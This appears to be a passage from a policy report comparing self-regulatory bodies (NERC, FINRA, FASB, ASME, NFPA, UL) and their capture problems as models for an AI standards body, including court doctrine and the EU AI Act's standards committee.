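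Covino expects safety advocates to object that the companies would police themselves and capture the rules. Covino's answer is to write strong oversight into the law, give civil society a say, and create or designate an agency with the technical competence to supervise.

NERC's history supports the first part of that answer, since its standards came fastest when FERC had ordered them. The second part is weaker. NERC reserves two segments of its ballot for consumers, but they have never filled them, probably because few consumer groups can spare an engineer to read drafts. A civil society seat on an AI standards body would therefore need to come with money for staff. Technical competence is not enough either. FERC's staff helped diagnose the cold-weather problem in 2011, but the commission ordered nothing before Uri.

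Covino also concedes that the grid's self-regulation took decades to evolve. NERC had been setting voluntary standards for nearly 40 years when the law made them binding, while the Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023.

Thomas would change the model where FERC is weakest, by letting the supervisor of an AI body write a rule itself. The supervisor could first order a rule on a given subject by a statutory deadline, as FERC can, and then write its own if the response was inadequate. This would give the industry a reason to produce a good draft the first time. Thomas takes the power to rewrite rules from finance, where the SEC already has it over FINRA.

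## Finance: FINRA and the accounting standards board

Several plans for an AI regulator start from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Others follow the model of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that decides how American companies measure their profits. FINRA enforces the rules it writes, whereas FASB only writes standards. Outside auditors check companies' accounts against these standards, and the SEC acts against companies that publish false accounts.

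### How FINRA works

The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers' associations regulate their own members under the SEC. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA's staff inspect the firms and bring cases before its own hearing panels, and a firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members fund FINRA through fees that depend mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. It also gets some money from fines, but none from Congress.

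FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, as Thomas notes. The firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. The board chooses the public governors from a nominating committee's list.

FINRA sends each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the securities laws. The SEC rarely uses its power to add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, but FINRA has to draft its rules knowing that the SEC could do so. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed the SEC's other powers in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), a case about horse racing. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over the enforcement of a rule, remove governors for cause, or end FINRA's role altogether.

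### What FINRA's record shows

FINRA's best-documented failure concerns Allen Stanford, who sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources. Its examiners did not pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities within their jurisdiction. The SEC did no better, although its inspector general found that its examiners in Texas had suspected a fraud since 1997. The case therefore gives little reason to think that a government agency would have caught Stanford sooner.

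FINRA filed about 1,400 new disciplinary cases in 2016 and about 450 in 2023. Its membership shrank by only about a seventh over those years, so a smaller industry explains little of the fall. Brokers may have behaved better, or FINRA may have become more lenient, and the case counts cannot show which.

Research on individual brokers is more informative. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct, including customer complaints settled for money. About half of those caught left their firms within a year, but 44 percent of those who left found another job in the industry in that time. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. FINRA could bar people from the industry, yet it was leaving many repeat offenders in it. But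 the economists got their data from BrokerCheck, FINRA's free public database, whereas INPO's grades for nuclear plants are secret, so nobody could use them for a similar study.

Public governors hold a majority on FINRA's board, which is supposed to prevent capture. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from the public's priorities. FINRA's rules could allow this. They bar public governors from having a material business relationship with a broker, but a retired financial executive can qualify once such ties have ended, and the sitting board, including its industry members, fills vacancies. But there is little evidence that drift has changed FINRA's decisions. FINRA does not normally publish how each governor voted, so outsiders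 cannot check whether public governors with careers in finance vote differently from the others.

Some critics think FINRA has moved too far from the industry. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that a body with a public majority was no longer a self-regulator, and that it lacked the safeguards that make a government agency accountable. Small brokers who face FINRA's penalties tend to agree, and some have sued.

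### FASB: a board that only writes

The SEC has had the legal power to set accounting rules since the 1930s, but has mostly left the work to private bodies. Until 1973, a committee of the accountants' professional association set the rules. Its members worked part-time and kept their jobs at accounting firms and companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced it that year. FASB's seven members work full-time, serve five-year terms and must cut their ties with former employers. The trustees of a private foundation appoint them. The board debates in public, publishes its drafts for comment and decides by majority vote.

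At first FASB relied on donations from accounting firms and companies, and on sales of its publications. Donors sometimes expected something in return. In 2001 Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light later that year, considered giving $500,000 to the foundation behind the new international accounting board. Enron's auditor wrote in an email that the company's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the rule-making.

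After Enron collapsed, Congress used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to replace the donations to FASB with a compulsory fee. Every listed company above a certain size pays a share based on its market value, and the SEC reviews the fee each year. Companies still fund FASB, but none can punish it by withholding money.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recommends this kind of body for AI and uses the international board as the main example. That board's predecessor was "a club" of accountants until the SEC refused to recognise its standards. In 2001 the members became full-time and cut ties with their firms, and in 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The Enron email suggests that cutting those ties was not enough to make the board independent, since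 the foundation that paid the members' salaries was still asking companies for money.

### Stock options: how companies went over the board's head

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. Under a 1972 rule, the expense of an option was the share price on the day of the grant minus the fixed price. If both were $50, the expense was zero. But the standard formula values such an option at about $20.60 if it lasts five years, the share pays no dividends and has a volatility of 40 percent a year, and interest rates are 4 percent. A company that granted a million of these options gave its staff options worth about $20.6 million and reported no expense.

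In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the value of employee stock options from their profits. Technology companies, which paid many of their employees in options, led the opposition, and the largest accounting firms joined them. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the proposal. Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard by vote. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, urged the board to retreat, and later called this his biggest mistake as chairman. FASB gave way that December. Its 1995 standard recommended the deduction but let companies disclose the cost in a footnote instead, and almost all did. The board wrote that the dispute had "threatened the future of accounting standards setting in the private sector."

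The opponents were right that a formula designed for traded options overvalues employee options, which employees cannot sell. But this justified using a lower value, not the old rule's value of zero.

FASB tried again in 2004, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. That July the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the deduction to options held by a company's five top executives. The bill would also have required companies to value these options as if the share price had no volatility. In the example above, that assumption alone would cut the value from $20.60 to about $9.10. The Senate did not vote on the bill, and FASB made the deduction compulsory in December.

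The compulsory fee may have helped the board hold firm the second time, but by then investors were also angry about the scandals, and hundreds of companies had started deducting the cost voluntarily.

Whether the 1994 retreat counts as capture depends on how one views Congress's role. A law overruling the unelected board would have had a good claim to democratic legitimacy. But the Senate's resolution was nonbinding and Lieberman's bill never became law, so the companies got the weaker standard without any legislator having to vote for it and defend it. The companies that gained and the stronger draft they defeated are also on record, which is the kind of evidence that the oil industry's critics mostly lacked.

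### Fair value: three weeks in 2009

During the financial crisis, banks held mortgage securities that hardly anyone would buy. Accounting rules required them to report many of these at fair value, roughly the price an orderly sale would bring that day. Banks argued that the few sales were panic sales and that the write-downs made sound banks look insolvent. In a study ordered by Congress, the SEC found in December 2008 that the rules had not played a meaningful part in that year's bank failures. It advised against suspending them but recommended clearer guidance for inactive markets.

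On March 12, 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules within weeks or Congress would do it. Two of their colleagues had already introduced a bill to move oversight of accounting standards from the SEC to a panel that included the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. FASB published proposals five days after the hearing, took comments for about two weeks and approved the changes on April 2. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a coalition of 31 financial firms and trade groups had spent $27.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter, on this and other issues.

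One change gave banks more freedom to disregard prices from distressed sales. The other, which passed three to two, changed how they reported lasting losses on bonds. Suppose a bank had paid $100 for a bond whose market price was now $60, and expected borrowers to fail to pay $10 of what they owed. Under the old rule, the bank had to deduct $40 from its profits once it judged that the loss would last. Under the new one, it deducted only the $10, as long as it did not intend to sell the bond and would probably not have to. The other $30 still reduced the bank's reported net worth, but not its profits.

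The new treatment is defensible, because a bank that keeps a bond until the borrowers repay it doesn't lose money from a temporary fall in its price. The haste is harder to defend, because investors had two weeks to comment on a change that many of them opposed, and the board's own members were almost evenly split. A fee had replaced FASB's donations in 2002, and its members had cut ties with their former employers, yet it changed its rules three weeks after a threat from Congress. These safeguards protect the board from individual companies, but not from companies that act together through legislators who can abolish it.

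### Why courts require a government superior

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a federal agency use its power but may not use that power on its own authority. The Constitution gives the federal government's powers only to Congress, the president and the courts. One reason for the doctrine is to stop firms from making binding rules for their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers agree with miners on working hours for the whole industry, including firms that objected. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

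The court applied the same idea in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used a private company to calculate how much telephone companies should pay into a subsidy fund. The court upheld this because the company did the arithmetic and the FCC made the decision.

The dispute over horse racing has tested how much control a government agency needs over a private rule-maker. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Five of its nine board members come from outside the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervised it, but had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The Fifth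 Circuit struck the arrangement down in November 2022. Congress responded the next month by giving the FTC the power to change the authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making system have upheld it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

These rulings could also affect other private standards. If courts came to require that regulators be able to rewrite such standards, NERC's arrangement would be in doubt, although FERC can at least reject a grid standard on policy grounds, which the FTC originally could not do with racing rules. The toy law looks more vulnerable to challenge, because new editions of the standard can take effect without the regulator's approval, and the regulator can object only on safety grounds.

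The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The racing authority can investigate, search premises, impose fines and sue, and the FTC can review a fine only afterwards. In one case its investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. The authority fined the vet $5,000 and banned them from practice for 14 months. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the law's enforcement provisions were unconstitutional. The judges compared them to a city letting car enthusiasts ticket speeding drivers and having the police review the fines later, where most people would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

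The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can write rules on how the authority investigates and can decide any disputed penalty afresh. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends this view with an example in which the authority watches a video of a race and penalises a jockey for using the riding crop too often. The FTC can watch the same video and reach its own decision, so the authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The example fits a jockey who appeals and gets the penalty suspended in the meantime, but it fits poorly for a search, which the FTC cannot undo, or for a trainer who settles because an appeal would cost too much.

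The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling, and in August the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Another petition asks whether Congress could let a private corporation choose the authority's directors, since the Constitution requires the president, the courts or heads of departments to appoint federal officers.

FINRA has fared better in court, though a case brought by Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, has limited one of its powers. FINRA tried to expel Alpine through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously that FINRA could not do this, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. The judges split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, and the majority left the larger constitutional questions open. The Supreme Court declined to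 hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. In April 2026 a trial judge dismissed the rest of the suit, holding that FINRA is a private body and so does not need officers appointed by the president, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The judge said that Alpine would have to take its claim that it has a right to a jury trial directly to an appeals court.

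The Fifth Circuit noted that the SEC has much more control over FINRA's enforcement than the FTC has over the racing authority's, but it gave no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. For now, a private body can safely write rules if a government agency can reject or change them, but its power to punish is open to challenge. An AI standards body modeled on FASB, which does not punish anyone, would therefore carry less legal risk than one modeled on FINRA.

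### When the president can dismiss the supervisor

The doctrine gives the final decision to a government agency, so it matters who controls the agency. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the members of some commissions from dismissal without good cause. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled that precedent by six votes to three and upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president must control the FTC because it exercises executive power (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)). The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). On the same day the court preserved the Federal Reserve's special position.

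Together, the two lines of cases make it hard to design a private rule-writer that is shielded from the president's influence. Courts want the agency to be able to overrule the private body, and the president can now replace the people who run the agency. So the more control the law gives the agency over the private body, the more influence the president gains over its rules.

Thomas concludes that independence has to come from the private body's own board, and proposes that only the board should be able to remove its members. This would protect them from a hostile president, but it could weaken the body in court. The Fifth Circuit counted the FTC's inability to remove the racing authority's directors against the authority, and contrasted it with the SEC's power to remove FINRA's governors for cause. A power to remove board members for proven misconduct, with an appeal to the courts, might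 satisfy both concerns.

The old protection also had limits. Presidents already chose which commissioner chaired the SEC, and the chairman who urged FASB to retreat on stock options in 1994 was responding to Congress. In 1978, the SEC refused to enforce a FASB standard on accounting for oil and gas exploration after smaller oil companies complained that the standard would make it harder for them to raise money.

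The protection did slow a new president's efforts to change a commission's majority, because commissioners served fixed terms. Now the main constraint is procedure. To rewrite a FINRA rule, the SEC must publish the change, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. These requirements apply much less to a private telephone call in which an official asks the board to withdraw a draft before anyone outside has seen it.

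## Boilers, electrical conduit and table saws: firms using standards against rivals

In the cases so far, companies mostly wanted weaker rules for their whole industry. A standard can also help one company against another, because customers and building inspectors tend to refuse products that do not meet it. In two American disputes that reached the Supreme Court, established manufacturers used a standards body to block a competitor's product. In a third dispute, over table saws, a standards body declined to require a new safety device, and both the device's inventor and the older manufacturers had money at stake.

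### A letter about boilers

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code, which 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code required every boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began to sell a different design, a fixed probe with a short delay before it cut off the fuel, because surging and bubbling can make the water seem too low for a moment. Early in 1971 a large gas company, Brooklyn Union, switched from M&M to Hydrolevel.

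The Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes M&M's response. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another M&M executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin also wrote the answer. Because he treated it as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it on the society's letterhead without checking it.

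According to the answer, the fuel had to stop as soon as the water reached the critical level, and a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous point. The second statement does not follow from the first. If the water falls an inch a minute and the device waits 30 seconds, the device would still cut the fuel in time with its probe mounted at least half an inch above the critical level. But M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

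When Hydrolevel found out and complained, the full committee replied in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays. It added a warning about them that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. Hydrolevel still had trouble selling its device. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in 1974, and ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the first letter. His role emerged the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel then sued. Before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

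M&M's side settled for $725,000 and the insurance company that employed Hardin for $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant. ASME argued that it should not pay for a scheme that it had neither approved nor profited from. The Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. Five of the six held that an organisation is liable for what its representatives do with the authority it appears to have given them. Customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME. The justices also considered incentives. Only ASME could change the procedure that had let one person answer on its behalf, but if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would do best to know as little as possible about its volunteers.

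The dissenters thought this rule too harsh on a non-profit body that answered 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. The trial court had set damages at more than $7 million, though an appeals court had already ordered a new calculation. The dissenters suggested that ASME might protect itself by refusing to answer questions. ASME had instead begun to publish the technical inquiries it received and its interpretations, and had corrected a few of those interpretations after reviewing them.

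The best evidence of M&M's intentions is a 1973 memo in which an executive recommended keeping James in the job. The executive credited James with persuading code committees to "legislate" in favor of M&M's products, called this "a planned strategy", and cited the company's market share of more than 70 percent as proof that it worked. The executive may have exaggerated to help James, but few companies put such a strategy in writing.

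### 230 votes against plastic conduit

In 1978 Carlon, which made a flexible plastic conduit (tubing that holds electrical wires), asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to add the product to the National Electrical Code. NFPA is a private body that revises the code every three years. At the time, 26 states had adopted the code word for word and 19 more had adopted it with changes, so contractors in most of the country could not use a conduit that the code left out.

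The panel responsible for that part of the code first rejected the plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979. NFPA's members still had to confirm this at their annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied Tube & Conduit, a leading maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to recruit new members. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. At oral argument in the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied's lawyer acknowledged that the 155 included employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and that the steel companies together had 230 votes. On May 20, 1980, the members rejected the plastic conduit, 394 to 390.

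The tactic worked because only 784 of NFPA's roughly 31,500 members voted. The 230 recruits were less than 1 percent of the membership but 58 percent of the winning side, and without them Carlon would have won by 390 to 164. NFPA's Standards Council and board of directors both turned Carlon down when it challenged the result. The council found that the steel companies had got around the association's rules but had not broken them.

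Carlon's parent company, Indian Head, sued, and a jury awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The jury found that packing the meeting had "subverted" NFPA's way of reaching consensus. But the trial judge threw out the verdict because of a 1961 Supreme Court decision, *Noerr*, which lets companies campaign together for laws that hurt their competitors, even by deceptive means. Allied argued that because states adopt the code almost automatically, influencing it amounts to lobbying them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission disagreed, because *Noerr* protects the constitutional right to petition the government, and NFPA is not part of the government. An appeals court reinstated the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in June 1988, by seven votes to two according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. According to LexPlug's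 *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the ruling means that a company with a financial interest can be liable for the harm that the private standard itself does to a competitor, even if governments adopt that standard.

Allied's safety concerns may have been valid. The courts accepted that there was scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous in a fire, and when NFPA allowed the conduit in 1984, it did so only in buildings of up to three storeys. The two federal agencies noted that giving a standards body accurate information about a competitor's safety problems would not normally break antitrust law. Allied could have relied on the fire evidence, but instead it hired voters, which gave NFPA no new information about whether the conduit was safe.

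### The saw that stops when it touches a finger

A table saw has a blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it. In 1999 Stephen Gass invented a system that puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade within milliseconds. In April 2003 Gass and others connected with his company, SawStop, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on all table saws. SawStop has sold saws with this brake since 2004.

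American law makes that difficult when the industry already has a standard. The agency can write its own rule only if it finds that the industry's standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately, or that too few companies will follow it. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome rule would reduce the risk adequately. The industry's standard for saws came from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing and standards organisation. From January 2010, it required a new kind of guard with separate parts that cover the blade and stop the wood from jumping back. The CPSC then had to work out whether the new guard reduced the risk enough, which took years because people keep their saws for a long time.

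The number of injuries did not fall. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 people for blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. About one in ten of the injuries in 2017 was an amputation. One of the agency's studies suggested that saws with the new guard might be safer, but many users took the guard off to see the blade better or to make certain cuts. The manufacturers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute, examined 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws with the new guard. In more than half of those cases, the user had removed it.

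UL held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on requiring saws to react to contact. To pass, a saw could cut no more than 4 millimetres into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre a second. UL chose that depth because deeper cuts usually need more than simple treatment. A finger at that speed travels that far in four thousandths of a second, so a guard that depends on the user's reactions could not pass. The CPSC's staff supported both proposals, but the ballots failed. In 2017 UL published the test as a recommended practice instead, and told the CPSC that the technology would make saws markedly safer.

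The CPSC proposed its own rule that year and a revised version in 2023, with a limit of 3.5 millimetres. It estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce 49,176 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, for a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the agency to finish the rule quickly.

One of the manufacturers' two serious objections was price. Small portable saws made up 79 percent of sales, and the cheapest cost $129, so even $100 of extra parts would have raised its price by more than three-quarters. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (2023) cites the CPSC's estimate that redesigning each model would cost between $100,000 and $700,000. The office, which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned the agency that most,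 if not all, small saw makers would leave the market.

The other objection was that SawStop owned the patents. When Bosch began selling a saw with a similar system, SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which barred Bosch's saw from the country in January 2017. Bosch's saw had worked about as well as SawStop's in the CPSC's tests, cutting the artificial finger by 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for SawStop's. If the federal rule had taken effect then, every other manufacturer would have had to license SawStop's technology or invent a way around its patents. On this view, SawStop was the company trying to use a standard against its rivals.

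The patent objection weakened over time. In a 2019 comment, reposted on the woodworking forum thread *Saw stop (USA)*, Gass said he had sold all his interest in the company and its patents. By 2023 two of the patents had expired, and another manufacturer, Felder, had introduced a system that detects a hand before it reaches the blade. But Feldman (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Proposed Table Saw Rule*, supported the manufacturers' request for more time to study the patent information, noting that the agency had only recently added it to the record. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up a key remaining patent if the rule took effect.

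The CPSC dropped the rule in 2025, after a change of leadership. The agency's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* groups it with proposals that the agency considered costly or harmful to competition. The formal notice appeared on September 29, more than 22 years after the petition, and contains no new analysis of injuries or costs (Federal Register, 2025). To return to the subject, the agency must start with a new proposal.

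The evidence of capture is weaker here than in the boiler and conduit cases. UL's standard did not stop SawStop from selling its saws. SawStop sued the large toolmakers in 2014, alleging that they had agreed to boycott its technology and worked together to keep it out of UL's standard. A federal appeals court rejected the claims about the standard, and later held that SawStop had brought the boycott claim too late. The manufacturers avoided a cost, but they also had reasonable doubts about price and patents. People later injured by ordinary saws had the most to lose from the failed ballots, and antitrust law gives them no right to a stricter standard.

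*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that private standards are the best practical way to govern AI, partly because companies will adopt strict ones to avoid regulation. But table saw makers faced the threat of regulation for more than two decades, and in that time they accepted a better guard but not the more expensive brake.

### What larger studies have found

Court cases cannot show how common these tactics are, because they leave out disputes that never reached court. The best-known attempt to measure influence more widely is *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They surveyed companies in several industries in the United States and Europe about product standards at ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, and about international accounting standards. They wanted to know which companies heard about new proposals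 early and which thought they had influenced the result.

Büthe and Mattli concluded that the most influential companies came from countries whose national standards bodies passed on information in time and spoke with a single voice. The size of a country's economy did not explain who had influence. In product standards this favored Europe, where one national body usually coordinates the work. The United States has hundreds of competing standards bodies, and American companies often learned of international proposals too late to change them. These findings rest on companies' own accounts of their influence, and a company may think it shaped a text that would have been the same without it. The survey also compared companies with each other, so it cannot show whether consumers had less influence than industry.

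Other studies used records instead of opinions. Aija Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, found that companies that also met in private industry groups contributed more to the official standards of the body that writes mobile phone standards. Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari (2011) compared patents that companies had declared essential to a mobile phone standard with similar undeclared patents. Technically important inventions were more likely to be declared, but the owner's involvement in writing the standard mattered more. Companies decide for themselves which patents to declare, so active participants may simply declare more of them.

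Conflicts between companies can also delay a standard without deciding its content. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, worked more slowly between 1993 and 2003. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe linked the slowdown to commercial conflicts as companies began to make money from the internet. The backgrounds of the people who write standards can also affect what they propose. Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna (2013) found that members of the American accounting standards board who came from financial services were more likely to propose standards that sacrificed reliability for relevance, partly because they favored fair-value methods. Those members had cut their ties with their former employers, so the pattern may reflect what they had learned there rather than a wish to help those firms.

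All four studies depended on unusually good records. According to Roberts and Ziosi, many standards bodies publish little about who proposed or drafted a standard, and no public dataset shows who follows which standards. As a result, nobody outside the committee can repeat this kind of research for most safety standards.

### Closing the gaps

NFPA now requires 180 days of membership before a person can vote at its technical meeting. That rule would have made the 1980 tactic much harder. The deadline for joining would have been November 22, 1979, before the panel approved the plastic conduit, so the steel companies would have had to pay for recruits without knowing whether they needed them. Members also can't propose just any change at the meeting. At one recorded session, they voted only on motions that the association had certified in advance, under published rules of conduct (NFPA, 2024).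 A company could still recruit members early, and the low turnout that made 230 votes decisive is harder to fix.

Interest categories, which limit each group's share of a committee, would not have exposed the boiler scheme. Hardin worked for an insurance company and would have counted as an insurer, not a manufacturer. But the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in that insurer and bought M&M within the year. To catch such ties, a committee would have to ask its members who owns their employers, and ask again when ownership changes.

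These limits also do little when a committee fails to adopt a requirement. Under a two-thirds rule, manufacturers with a third of the seats need only one ally to block a new requirement. Lowering the threshold would make it easier to add a safety device, but it would also have made it easier for M&M or the steel companies to use a code to exclude a competitor.

Internal appeals failed in both cases that reached the Supreme Court. ASME cleared its own officials because it did not know what James had done. NFPA's appeal bodies knew how the steel companies had got their votes, but had no rule against it. Hydrolevel and Carlon got redress only after going outside the standards body, to journalists, senators and juries. That route suits companies that stand to lose sales, and it is slow. Carlon waited eight years from the vote to the Supreme Court's decision, and Hydrolevel had stopped trading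 before its trial.

The threat of damages seems to have changed how standards bodies behave. ASME began publishing its interpretations because of Hydrolevel's lawsuit, so a competitor can now see an unfavorable one without waiting for a customer to mention it. In 2004 Congress reduced the threat to standards bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, which limits a body's liability to actual rather than triple damages if it notifies the government of its work. This addresses the dissenters' fear that one dishonest volunteer could bankrupt a non-profit society. Companies that take part in the committees get no such protection, so one that does what M&M or Allied did still faces triple damages.

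## The EU AI Act and the committee writing its standards

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and left much of the technical detail to a private standards committee. While boiler codes and saw standards concern physical injury, the AI committee also has to work out what companies must do to keep their software from discriminating. Its drafts came so late that the EU postponed the rules that depended on them.

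### From the Act to the Official Journal

The committee's work concerns "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, scoring people for credit and helping the police. Annex I lists products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, and an AI system in one of them can also count as high-risk if it affects safety. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee the system and make it accurate enough for its purpose.

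The Act states most of these requirements in general terms. Training data, for example, must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A company that makes software for ranking job applicants still has to decide how many older applicants its data should include and how many errors are too many.

Since 1985, the EU has handled product safety through laws that state "essential requirements" and European standards that explain how to meet them. The Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries, such as Germany's DIN. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Its experts join through their national bodies and write drafts in working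 groups. Each draft goes out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and the national bodies normally vote on the final text.

The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Companies that follow the cited standard gain a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's guide to the process, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that a system breaks the rules. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, so the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses.

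Under some product laws, manufacturers that follow the cited standards can also avoid an outside inspection, as European toy makers can. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets such manufacturers keep that option for a high-risk AI system only if they have also applied standards covering all the Act's requirements for the system. A manufacturer could therefore need an outside inspection if even one standard is missing.

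The European Commission can influence a draft standard but cannot write it. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and warn of problems but do not draft or vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. If it does cite one, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

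As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. FERC has no such power over grid standards. The Commission may do this if no suitable standard is likely to be cited soon and, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline or their standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. It must first consult an advisory forum of outside interests, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. A provider that does not follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

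JTC 21 missed its first deadline in April 2025, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use its power to write the specifications itself. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance, which gives no presumption of conformity, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. The Commission has limited expertise for writing specifications. About a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. But if JTC 21 expects the Commission not to step in, it has less reason to hurry.

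### What the quality management standard adds

The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on quality management. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system and lists 13 things it must include. These include procedures for testing the AI system before, during and after development, a plan for managing data, a way to report serious incidents, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what.

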